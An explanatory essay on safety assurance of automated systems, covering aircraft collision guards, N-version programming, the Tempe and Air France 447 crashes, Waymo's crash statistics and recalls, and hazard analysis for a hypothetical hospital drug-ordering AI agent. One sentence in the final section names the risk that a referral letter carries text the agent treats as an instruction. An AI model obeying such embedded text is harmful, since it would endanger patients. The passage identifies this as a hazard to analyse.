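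Auto GCAS is meant to prevent pilots from flying working aircraft into the ground. According to Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, these crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, while Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. The counts may differ only because they were written at different times. The laboratory also says the system can prevent 98% of these crashes, but it helped develop the system, and the number of saves can't confirm that figure without the number of crashes that still happened.

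Even so, the saves are good evidence that a guard can work, though avoiding the ground is a task unusually well suited to one. The ground doesn't move, so the guard can use a stored map. It needs data on the aircraft's position and motion, but not on the pilot's mission or why he has stopped flying. And when an aircraft is about to hit the ground, pulling up is nearly always safe.

Deciding when the guard should pull the aircraft up takes more care. Fighter pilots fly low on purpose, and if the guard kept interrupting them, they would want to switch it off. The guard therefore waits until the last moment, which avoids most needless interventions but leaves little margin for an error in the map or the aircraft's estimated position.

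### A table of the network's mistakes

A collision-avoidance network is an even more favourable case, because engineers already have the table of right answers it imitates. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) built such a system at the German Aerospace Center. They used two simplified open-source relatives of ACAS Xu, one for advising turns and the other for climbs and descents.

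After training the networks, the researchers ran them on every entry in the original tables and put each entry that a network got wrong into a smaller table, the safety net. In use, the program checks this table first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there. A bad network therefore makes the system larger, because the table has to hold more corrections, but it doesn't make the system less accurate.

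Christensen and colleagues wanted the networks to memorise a finite table, so they trained and tested them on the same complete data instead of keeping the test data separate, as is usual.

| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average share the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of all networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
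| Size of the safety net | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

The two combined systems take up about 5 and 223 mebibytes. Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4 gibibytes or more that a tables-only version would need, and with the 512 megabytes of memory in a current flight management computer. Around 800,000 corrections take up most of the second system, though the researchers estimate that more compact storage would shrink it to about 20 mebibytes.

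The guarantee of correct output holds only at the points listed in the tables. When the aircraft are between those points, the program uses the nearest point. The original systems blended the values of neighbouring points, so the program's advice there can differ from theirs. The test versions are also much simpler than the real systems. The version for turns assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, and Christensen and colleagues estimate that a full version would have about 10,000 times as many entries per network.

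Fenn and colleagues had already raised a more basic objection to an earlier design of this type. The engineers need a correct answer for every situation before they start, so they could in principle do without the network. They use it to save memory, which is a good reason on an aircraft with old computers, and the method does deal with the network's errors. But it can't help a network that detects pedestrians, because nobody has a table of all possible street scenes with the right answer for each. Agreement with a table also doesn't show that the table's advice prevents collisions.

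### What a guard needs

A guard is useful when checking a command is easier than choosing one. For example, checking that a car can stop before the next obstacle takes one line of arithmetic, which is much easier than planning a route through traffic. But the calculation requires the obstacle's position. If the guard relies on the network's list of objects and the network has missed a pedestrian, the guard will calculate that the road is clear and approve the command.

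Fenn and colleagues describe this as circular, because the guard is meant to make up for untrusted perception but needs trustworthy perception to do so. They discuss one proposal that enlarges the box a detector draws around each object by enough to cover the detector's usual placement errors. This helps when the box is slightly out of place, but not when the detector has missed a pedestrian, because then there is no box to enlarge.

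Another proposal is for the guard to detect unfamiliar images and ignore the network's output for them. Many such guards are also networks trained on data, so engineers have to demonstrate their reliability with the same methods that were inadequate for the networks they guard. The guarded network's confidence score isn't a safe substitute for a guard, since it can be high when the answer is wrong.

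The guard could instead use a different sensor for a simpler task. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, can detect something solid 20 metres ahead without identifying it, and a car should usually avoid hitting solid things whatever they are. This avoids much of the recognition problem, but a guard that reacts only to objects already in the road can't anticipate a child about to run out from the pavement. To brake early enough, it would have to predict what people will do, which would make it nearly as complex as the system it checks.

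Engineers also disagree about how separate the guard's sensors should be from the main system's. Fenn and colleagues cite a paper by Jha, Rushby and Shankar, who argue that the main system will surely have better perception than its guard, so the guard should use the same inputs. Sharing inputs gives the guard better information, but a dirty lens could then mislead both systems. Whether sharing is worthwhile depends on how often the sensors cause problems, compared with the software that interprets their data.

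False alarms limit every guard for a car. A guard that checks the road ten times a second and wrongly intervenes once in 100,000 checks would brake needlessly about every three hours. On a busy road, each of those stops could cause a crash, so developers have a reason to make the guard less sensitive or add a delay, but both changes let more real dangers through.

Even a guard that detects every danger needs something safe to do next. A car can stop on an empty street, but stopping is much less safe in the fast lane of a motorway and can be fatal on a level crossing with a train coming. An aircraft can't stop in flight. Pulling up keeps an F-16 from hitting the ground, but somebody still has to fly and land it afterwards.

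The backup may also be much less capable than the network. Developers often use a network because conventional software can't do the job, in which case a conventional backup can't fully replace it. Fenn and colleagues say the backup might offer only a reduced, "limp home" service, and that engineers must consider how often the system will rely on it. A car that pulls over once a year is a nuisance, but if cars pulled over whenever it rained at dusk, thousands might stop on the same roads at once.

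### Redundancy and separately written versions

Aircraft makers guard against broken hardware by fitting several copies of a part. Suppose three computers each fail once in 10,000 hours and the aircraft follows whichever two agree. If they fail independently, the chance that at least two fail in the same hour is about

$$3\times(10^{-4})^2 = 3\times10^{-8}$$

Now suppose that one failure in a hundred comes from something that disables all three, such as a shared power supply. This adds a $10^{-6}$ chance of failure per hour, more than 30 times the original figure. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it can easily account for most of the remaining risk in a well-built redundant system.

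Three copies of one program all contain the same bugs. In the late 1970s researchers proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification and the system takes a majority vote. The promised gain depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in the 1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

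Knight and Leveson asked students at two American universities to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked separately and had instructions not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 test cases, so that the tests would not filter out the same errors from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 accepted programs on the same million inputs and compared the results with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

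Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. If program $i$ fails with probability $p_i$ and the failures are independent, the probability that none fails on a given input is

$$P_0=\prod_{i=1}^{27}(1-p_i)$$

and the probability that exactly one fails is

$$P_1=\sum_{i=1}^{27}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\,P_0$$

The remaining probability, $1-P_0-P_1$, is the chance that two or more programs fail on the same input. If failures were independent, the measured failure rates predict that this would happen on about 127 of the million inputs. It happened on 1,255, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence because the result was about 100 standard deviations from the prediction.

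The students had not copied from each other, since the shared errors that Knight and Leveson examined appeared at both universities. The students had found the same parts of the problem difficult. For instance, the program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification, because other researchers had already used it and they had corrected it themselves.

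The experiment used small programs, one problem and mostly inexperienced programmers, and Knight and Leveson said that it doesn't show N-version programming to be useless. Voting may still improve reliability. They refuted the practice of calculating the improvement by multiplying failure rates together.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and found that groups of versions were more reliable on average than single programs. The Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) compares the results with the original ones. Agents from five companies wrote 69 programs in Pascal, Python and Rust, and 48 passed the acceptance test. If failures were independent, two or more of the Pascal programs would have failed together on about 6 inputs, but they did so on 426. The figures were 57 and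 424 for Python, and 6 and 424 for Rust. The agents' programs failed less often than the students' had, but shared failures were still about 7 times as common as independence predicts in Python and about 70 times in Pascal and Rust, compared with 10 times for the students. Changing the supplier or the language therefore did not make the errors independent.

Versions can also be used to detect errors instead of outvoting them. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, which had two different programs for its slats and flaps. If their outputs differed for long enough, the system disconnected, and the crew could still land safely without it. Swedish railways used two programs for signalling and turned the lights red when the results differed. Neither system has to determine which program is right, because each has a safe state to fall back on. Both still fail if their two programs make the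 same mistake.

Separately trained networks can also fail together. If two companies train pedestrian detectors on photographs with hardly any wheelchairs, both detectors may miss someone in a wheelchair, however different their designs. Collecting the data separately would help, though two teams could easily overlook the same people. Adding a radar to a camera is a better choice than adding a second network for the same images, because the radar is more likely to fail in different conditions. But engineers would still have to measure how often the radar and camera fail together.

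### The operator in Tempe

Most aircraft and many cars have a person as the last backup. People can deal with situations that no designer thought of, as the crew did on the flight before the Lion Air crash. But a person whose job is to wait for rare failures has little to do and tends to stop watching.

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crossing. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) shows that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The car was travelling at 45 miles per hour, so it was then about 110 metres away. It could have stopped in about 30 metres with firm braking on the dry road.

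The system repeatedly reclassified the woman, but never as a pedestrian. According to *Blind Spot*, an account of the crash published by DeepLearning.AI, it restarted its tracking each time, so it had no history from which to work out that she was walking into the car's path. With 1.5 seconds left, it classified her as a stationary object and planned to steer around her. It then identified her as a moving bicycle on a collision course.

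By that time the car needed to brake harder than Uber's software allowed. The NTSB found that Uber had designed the software not to brake hard when it could no longer avoid a crash, even to reduce the force of the impact, and relied on the operator to act instead. The system sounded an alert about 0.2 seconds before the car hit her, far too late for anyone to respond.

The operator had been looking down towards her phone, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that she was watching a video on it. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and named her distraction as the probable cause.

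It also criticised Uber for failing to plan for automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The operator was on the second lap of a fixed test route, and the car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. Less than five months earlier, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. Uber had also disabled Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking whenever its own system was driving.

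Volvo's system was the closest thing the car had to a separate guard. The NTSB found that Uber had taken away a layer of protection by removing the system without fully replacing its functions. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's system available again and told investigators that its own new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. So the car's sensors had detected the pedestrian in time, and the failure was in how the rest of the system used their data.

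### Air France 447 and the time to take over

Even an attentive operator can fail if an automated system hands over control suddenly and in confusing circumstances. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked its airspeed probes and the autopilot disconnected. One pilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed and stalled. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found that the crew never recognised the stall, although the warning sounded, and that the two co-pilots had not practised flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed.

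In normal operation, the A330's computers prevent a pilot from stalling the aircraft. That protection also depended on the airspeed readings, and the computers turned it off when the readings disagreed. The ice therefore disabled the autopilot and the guard together, and gave false information to the pilots, who were the backup. The readings recovered within about a minute, but by then the pilots had lost track of what the aircraft was doing.

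These pilots had years of training, which someone in a driverless car may not have. If a car gave its driver ten seconds' notice before handing over at 120 km/h, it would still have to drive itself safely for about 330 metres. It therefore needs an automatic fallback for any failure that needs a faster response. Alves and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about aircraft with fewer pilots, where automation will have to deal with problems it now hands to the crew.

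People are more useful as backups when the system can first put itself in a safe state. A driverless taxi that has stopped at a confusing roadblock can wait while someone works out what to do. Waymo's cars, for example, send requests for advice to remote assistants.

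## Judging safety from miles driven and incidents investigated

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. Counting crashes over that distance is a good way to judge the risk of common outcomes such as injuries, without relying on arguments about data, guards and remote assistants. Deaths are so rare that judging their risk this way takes far more miles than most people expect, and some dangerous behaviour never appears in crash counts.

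### What a clean record proves

The formula for failure-free hours of flight software works for miles too. If a fleet has the same small chance $p$ of causing a death in every mile, the chance that it drives $n$ miles without one is about $e^{-np}$. Engineers can reject a value of $p$ with 95% confidence if a fleet that dangerous would have had less than a 5% chance of such a clean record. The highest rate they can't reject is given by

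$$e^{-np}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

so after $n$ miles without a death, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below $3/n$.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, applied this to American roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles:

$$n=\frac{2.996}{1.09\times10^{-8}}\approx 275\text{ million miles}$$

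A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover about 274 million miles. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, complains that the report overlooks two 1993 papers, one by Butler and Finelli and the other by Littlewood and Strigini, that reached the same kind of result for flight software.

The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes no deaths. With one death, the fleet would need about 435 million miles to support the same conclusion. Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring a death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

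Driverless Future objects that Kalra and Paddock should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, since two deaths in the same crash are not independent events. That raises the minimum distance only slightly, to 291 million miles. Counting injuries instead changes it much more. Police recorded 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would show that a fleet injures people less often than that.

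### How Waymo compares itself with human drivers

Waymo starts with police crash records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, and leaves out motorways because its cars have driven few miles on them. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since crowded districts have more crashes.

Waymo also raises its estimate of human drivers' injury crash rate, because people don't report about 32% of these crashes to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, rather than 82%.

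A fair comparison with human drivers also has to count crashed vehicles per mile, not crashes per mile. A crash between two human drivers counts as two crashed vehicles, while a driverless car that hits a human-driven car adds only one vehicle to its fleet's total. American crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so comparing human crashes per mile with crashed Waymo cars per mile would make Waymo look almost twice as bad as it is.

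The crash counts in this table are calculated from the reductions Waymo publishes. Waymo shows its confidence intervals only as bars on a chart, so the intervals here come from a simple calculation that treats the human rate as exactly known.

| Outcome | Crashes expected with human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
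| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |

Waymo counts all these crashes no matter who was at fault. Chance can't explain differences this large, so for these cars on these streets, the reduction in injuries is about as well established as road statistics allow. The figure for serious injuries is less certain. Waymo classifies those crashes from police reports and marks a case as unknown if it can't get the report in time. Three more cases would double the count, though the reduction would still be about 90%.

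The improvement also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) quotes Waymo's claim to be more than ten times safer than the average driver. That fits the data on serious injuries and injured pedestrians, but the ratio for all injury crashes is between five and six.

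It isn't yet clear whether Waymo's cars are involved in fewer deaths per mile than human drivers. Waymo has driven almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but not without a fatal crash. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. A driver in the stopped Waymo could have done little to prevent this, but a count that ignores fault has to include it. The national death rate is also a poor comparison for a fleet that hardly uses motorways. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to test deaths separately, and groups them with serious injuries instead.

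Waymo does offer indirect evidence about deaths. It reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results make fewer deaths likely, but they depend on how realistic the simulations were, and they can't include new kinds of fatal crash that only a computer would cause.

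### What independent researchers found

The best outside check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Driverless-car companies had to report even trivial contact, and the researchers dealt with this differently from Waymo. They read the description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They judged that only 22% of 736 crashes definitely or possibly met that standard.

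Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles by the end of 2024, a rate 68% lower than human drivers'. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4% higher, though Waymo had driven few miles there. Teoh and colleagues did not weight the human figures towards the districts where Waymo drives most, which may partly explain the smaller reduction in San Francisco.

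These researchers had to judge each crash subjectively, and they still depended on Waymo for the mileage. But they had no stake in the outcome, and they reached a similar result using a different method.

Critics also object to comparing Waymo's cars with the average driver. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, points out that this average includes people who are drunk or tired. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on roads as they are, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which injury claims were 92% lower than for all drivers and 90% lower than for people driving the newest cars. Modern safety equipment therefore explains little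 of the gap, but the study only partly answers Jacobs's objection, because drivers of the newest cars also include people who are drunk or tired.

Jacobs also notes that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits of about 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Slower crashes injure fewer people. Waymo's weighting by district should remove some of this difference, but probably not all of it.

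Another objection is that driverless cars are often empty, so there are fewer people in them to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used reports from all American operators to compare the share of crashes that injured someone. It found 28% for driverless cars and 66% for human drivers. The share was 44% for driverless cars with passengers, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags open whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes in which airbags opened fell by as much as crashes with injuries. Empty seats may make each crash less harmful, but they can't explain the large drop in serious collisions.

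A report by Impact NYC claimed that Waymo's cars have a significantly higher rate of serious or fatal crashes than New York's for-hire vehicles. Miller (2026) says this claim is wrong. By Waymo's count, the rate is based on about three crashes, which is too few for a precise comparison with any particular group of drivers.

None of this applies to other companies, because operators don't have to publish their mileage and Waymo is the only one whose figures Teoh and colleagues could use. Jang avoids the problem by comparing types of crash instead of rates, and finds that single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one car turns across another's path each make up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes. But two fleets can have the same mix of crashes even if one crashes ten times as often.

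### New software, new cities and new weather

Waymo's 271 million miles combine many versions of its software. The company says it pools the miles because smaller samples would give less certain results, and relies on tests before each release to show that the new version is safe. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the effect of the whole service, but it provides less evidence about the version on the road today.

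A version released in August 2025 was in wide use for about eight weeks, during which the fleet drove some 2 million miles a week, or 16 million in total. If nobody had been seriously hurt, engineers could have been 95% confident that the rate of serious-injury crashes was below 0.19 per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers. So eight weeks without a serious injury would barely show that the new version was better than human drivers, and by then its replacement was ready. Earlier versions provide some evidence about a new one, but only if someone can show that the change didn't affect the behaviour in question.

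Results from a new city are also hard to judge because the cars have driven relatively few miles there. In Atlanta, Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, based on 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would be expected to have about two over that distance, with roughly a 15% chance of having none. Atlanta's result is encouraging mainly because of the cars' record elsewhere. How well that record applies to a new city depends on how similar the driving conditions are, and none of Waymo's five cities gets much snow.

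Companies usually start with a few cars and add more if nothing goes wrong. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) cites work by Bishop and colleagues, who call this "confidence bootstrapping" and argue that it is inevitable, because any claim of extreme reliability might be wrong. A small fleet limits the harm if the cars are unsafe, but the company takes longer to learn whether they are.

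### The school buses

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for such a bus and then drove on too early. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its software already had a feature to keep the cars from blocking buses, and that the August release changed how it predicted other road users' movements. Together, these individually sensible features sometimes caused the software to classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on.

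Waymo's monitoring picked up an event on 22 September that the company later identified as the first. In October its engineers noticed that such events had become more common and found the cause. By 17 November, Waymo had updated all 3,067 affected cars, and in December it filed a recall. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

The August release can't explain every case, because Atlanta's schools had recorded six violations since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). In Austin, the school district issued another citation after the update, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during the hours when children travel. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman says that Waymo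 refused, and asks what rule a company should follow for stopping when it has proof that its software is breaking the law. Waymo said the updated cars already did better than human drivers around school buses.

On 12 January 2026, a different part of the system, remote assistance, failed. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. The car then prompted a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Nobody was hurt.

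Five human drivers passed the same bus, so Waymo's comparison with people has some basis. But the car had correctly stopped, then moved off, acting on a wrong answer from a human assistant. Correcting the software's own decisions about when to move off would therefore not have prevented this. A safer design might keep the car stationary while its own cameras still show flashing lights, whatever the assistant replies. The NTSB's account is preliminary, and the agency has not yet determined a probable cause.

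In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the 2025 update had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and that most of the known incidents came after Waymo said it had updated every car. Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March. If that is right, it is strong evidence of improvement. In Austin alone, the cars had been committing about 1.5 violations a week, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses*. At that rate, there would have been about 30 more in the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and the inquiry. This comparison assumes that schools and police kept looking as carefully as before, and it doesn't explain why the first update wasn't enough.

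None of this would have shown up in the injury statistics, because no car hit a child. Passing a stopped school bus usually hurts no one, so the behaviour raises the injury rate only after someone has been hurt. Koopman, an engineer who considers Waymo's statistical claims overstated, expects the public to judge driverless cars one incident at a time, even though that may not save the most lives. Single incidents can also reveal a flaw before it hurts anyone, as the school bus cases did, and that is a better reason to examine them.

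### The flooded roads and the shared fleet

The second problem was that, on faster roads, Waymo's software might slow the car for standing water and then drive into it, which could cause a loss of control. *Ads software may allow vehicle to drive onto a flooded roadway* (2026) summarises the recall of up to 3,791 vehicles, reported to NHTSA on 1 May 2026. Waymo had no permanent fix when it filed the recall, so in the meantime it limited where and when the cars could operate.

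Tens of millions of miles on dry roads in Phoenix provide very little evidence of how a driverless car will handle a flooded road. Shrinking the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the cars are allowed to drive, was a sound response, but it works only if the company can tell in time which roads are flooding.

Both recalls show that when thousands of cars share the same software, they can all have the same fault. In the school-bus filing, Waymo estimated that 100% of the affected vehicles had the defect, which the August release had spread to every car within weeks. Human drivers who pass school buses do so for their own reasons, and most drivers never do it.

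The correction spread just as fast. Waymo updated its fleet in 12 days because it owns all its cars and didn't have to write to owners or wait for them to visit a garage. By contrast, fining one of the five people who passed the bus in Austin would not have taught the other four anything. A fast update still helps only once engineers understand the fault, and the new version has little driving experience behind it.

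Shared software also makes the confidence intervals less reliable. They are calculated as if one crash made another no more likely, which is roughly true of separate drivers. If a faulty release caused ten crashes in a week, the past record would not have predicted them, however narrow the interval. Waymo reduces this risk by releasing updates to only part of the fleet at first.

### Who finds out, and how

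NHTSA and the NTSB both investigate driverless cars, but the NTSB is not a regulator (Education Week, 2026). It determines the probable cause of an accident and makes non-binding recommendations. Because it doesn't write rules for cars, it can criticise NHTSA as freely as it criticises companies. After the Tempe crash, it urged NHTSA to require companies to submit safety assessments, which had been voluntary, before testing on public roads.

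The NTSB's investigations are thorough but slow. Koopman expects the school-bus report to take one to two years, and Waymo will have replaced its software many times by then. The most useful findings will be those that still apply to later versions, such as how a company should design questions for its remote assistants.

Mandatory crash reports are faster and cover every operator. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes in which automation was engaged within 30 seconds of impact. NHTSA did not design the reports to measure crash rates, and companies must report crashes but not miles. Several companies may also report the same crash, so Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 incidents. In June 2025 NHTSA raised the reporting threshold to roughly the level at which police would record a crash, so a drop in reports after that date doesn't mean the cars got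 safer.

The companies also write the crash descriptions themselves. Jang had a language model read them and decide which vehicle had struck the other. The recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only seven of them. Jang attributes this to how the companies frame events. The model's mistakes may account for some of the discrepancy, but researchers should still use the recorded facts where they can.

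The biggest gap in crash reports is that they leave out incidents that don't end in a crash. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* opened the first school-bus investigation. It lists one incident, which the agency learned about from the media.

Aviation has a way to collect such near misses. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA. The FAA and NASA responded by setting up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics report their mistakes to NASA, which removes the names before sharing what it learns. The FAA generally doesn't penalise people for unintentional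 violations that they report promptly, unless an accident or a crime was involved.

Voluntary reports include only what people notice and choose to share, so they can't be used to calculate a rate. They are useful for finding hazards that nobody was counting. A driverless car has no pilot to write a report, but remote assistants and engineers could write one, and the car's recordings would often show more than a pilot remembers. Persuading competing companies to share this information would be harder. Waymo's software treated waiting for a school bus as blocking it. If another company's software has the same fault, its engineers need to know about Waymo's before their own cars repeat it.

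### The Cybercab inquiry

All these methods depend on cars that are already on the road. Much of the American regulator's examination of vehicles does too, because manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a few Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla told NHTSA that it had certified them as meeting all applicable standards. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency opened an inquiry the same day into the process and technical data behind that certification, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles.

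A manufacturer can test a mirror against a standard for mirrors. If it decides that the standard isn't "applicable" to a car with no driver, there is nothing to test, and compliance depends on its interpretation of the rule. NHTSA says it will consider how far Tesla relied on such interpretations.

NHTSA acted quickly by opening its inquiry on the first day, though an inquiry doesn't mean that it has found a violation. Tesla had put only a few cars into service, so any correction would cost much less than after its planned expansion. But passengers could already ride in the cars while the agency was asking for the evidence. The federal standards mostly concern equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, so Tesla could answer every question about its certification without showing how well the Cybercab's software drives.

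## Applying the same steps to general-purpose AI

Tesla had a vehicle to certify, but the developer of a language model sells a program with no physical parts to inspect, for uses that customers will think of later. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that such a model is difficult to assure because its behaviour is learned, which hampers specification and verification, and because its use is unknown, which hampers the first five steps, from describing the environment to validating the requirements.

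Progress on one of these problems does little to solve the other. Even if researchers could explain every weight in a language model, its developer still couldn't list the hazards, because customers could use it in settings as different as a pharmacy and a film studio.

### A component without an aircraft

The FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but never software on its own, because the hazards depend on where the software is used. By that reasoning, a language model could not be certified as safe on its own, but a hospital's ordering system that contains one might be.

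An engine maker can get a certificate for an engine that several types of aircraft will use, and an AI company could argue that its model is a similar component. But an engine has one job, and its maker states the temperatures and speeds within which the engine can operate. A model's developer would have to publish comparable limits, and customers who kept to them would no longer be using a general-purpose model.

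Some qualities of software don't depend on how it is used. Bloomfield and Rushby include disciplined coding, testing and reliable version records among these, and compare them to the quality of the metal in a part. They find that much of the discussion of AI assurance concerns such qualities. Evidence of them is useful, but it doesn't show that a product built with the software will be safe. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking which general claims about a model would be most valuable to the people who build products on it. For a hospital, these would probably be quite modest, for example that the version won't change without notice, or that the model misreads numbers in long documents no more often than a stated rate.

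*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Its definition of a developer excludes companies that build products on someone else's model. That suits a decision about releasing the model, but the developer then argues for the model's safety without knowing about a hospital that uses it. The hospital, in turn, has to argue for the safety of a system whose most important part it can't examine.

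### The drug-ordering agent, step by step

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend taking representative uses through all eight steps. A reasonable one to try is the invented AI agent that drafts 10 million drug orders a year for a group of hospitals. A pharmacist and an automatic dose limit check every draft, and the hospitals will accept one dangerous order a year getting past both.

Describing the environment is mostly familiar work. The hospitals know their wards, staff and record system, and can audit the records to see how often a patient's weight is wrong. They know much less about how doctors will write requests once those doctors rely on the agent. The environment also includes every document the agent reads, and a referral letter could contain text that the model treats as an instruction. It includes the supplier too, because Bloomfield and Rushby count the distribution of updates among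 the risks of an AI service. They cite the 2024 CrowdStrike crash, when a faulty update to security software disabled computers around the world.

The system requirements specify what the agent should achieve on the ward. Each draft must carry out the doctor's decision for the right patient, and the agent must not choose the treatment itself. In practice, much of this goes into a system prompt, the standing instructions a company writes for a model in ordinary language. Zietsman points out that a company can deploy such a prompt without defining success, what the agent may refuse, or when the instructions expire. In a companion study, 37% of AI governance documents fell below a quality threshold, though the threshold comes from the same research programme.

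For the hazard analysis, the hospitals can use STPA's four ways a command can be unsafe. The agent could draft a penicillin order for a patient with an allergy, fail to draft an antibiotic order that the doctor requested, draft it hours late, or let a blood thinner continue past its end date. Writing this list doesn't require understanding the model, and experienced nurses would probably write a better one than the model's developers. But the hospitals have little history of accidents with such agents, so they have to draw on accidents with earlier ordering systems.

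The safety requirements follow from the hazards. No order may exceed the safe dose for the patient's recently measured weight, and no single fault, such as a wrong entry in the record, may let a dangerous order past both checks. The hospitals also have their limit of one a year, which they had to choose themselves because no regulator has published a table of severities and probabilities for drafting agents.

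The hospitals would have to revise the requirements several times while validating them. The requirements so far don't cover orders that the agent never drafts, so the hospitals might add an alarm for any request that has produced no order after an hour. They would then have to consider what nurses will do if the alarm sounds 40 times a day.

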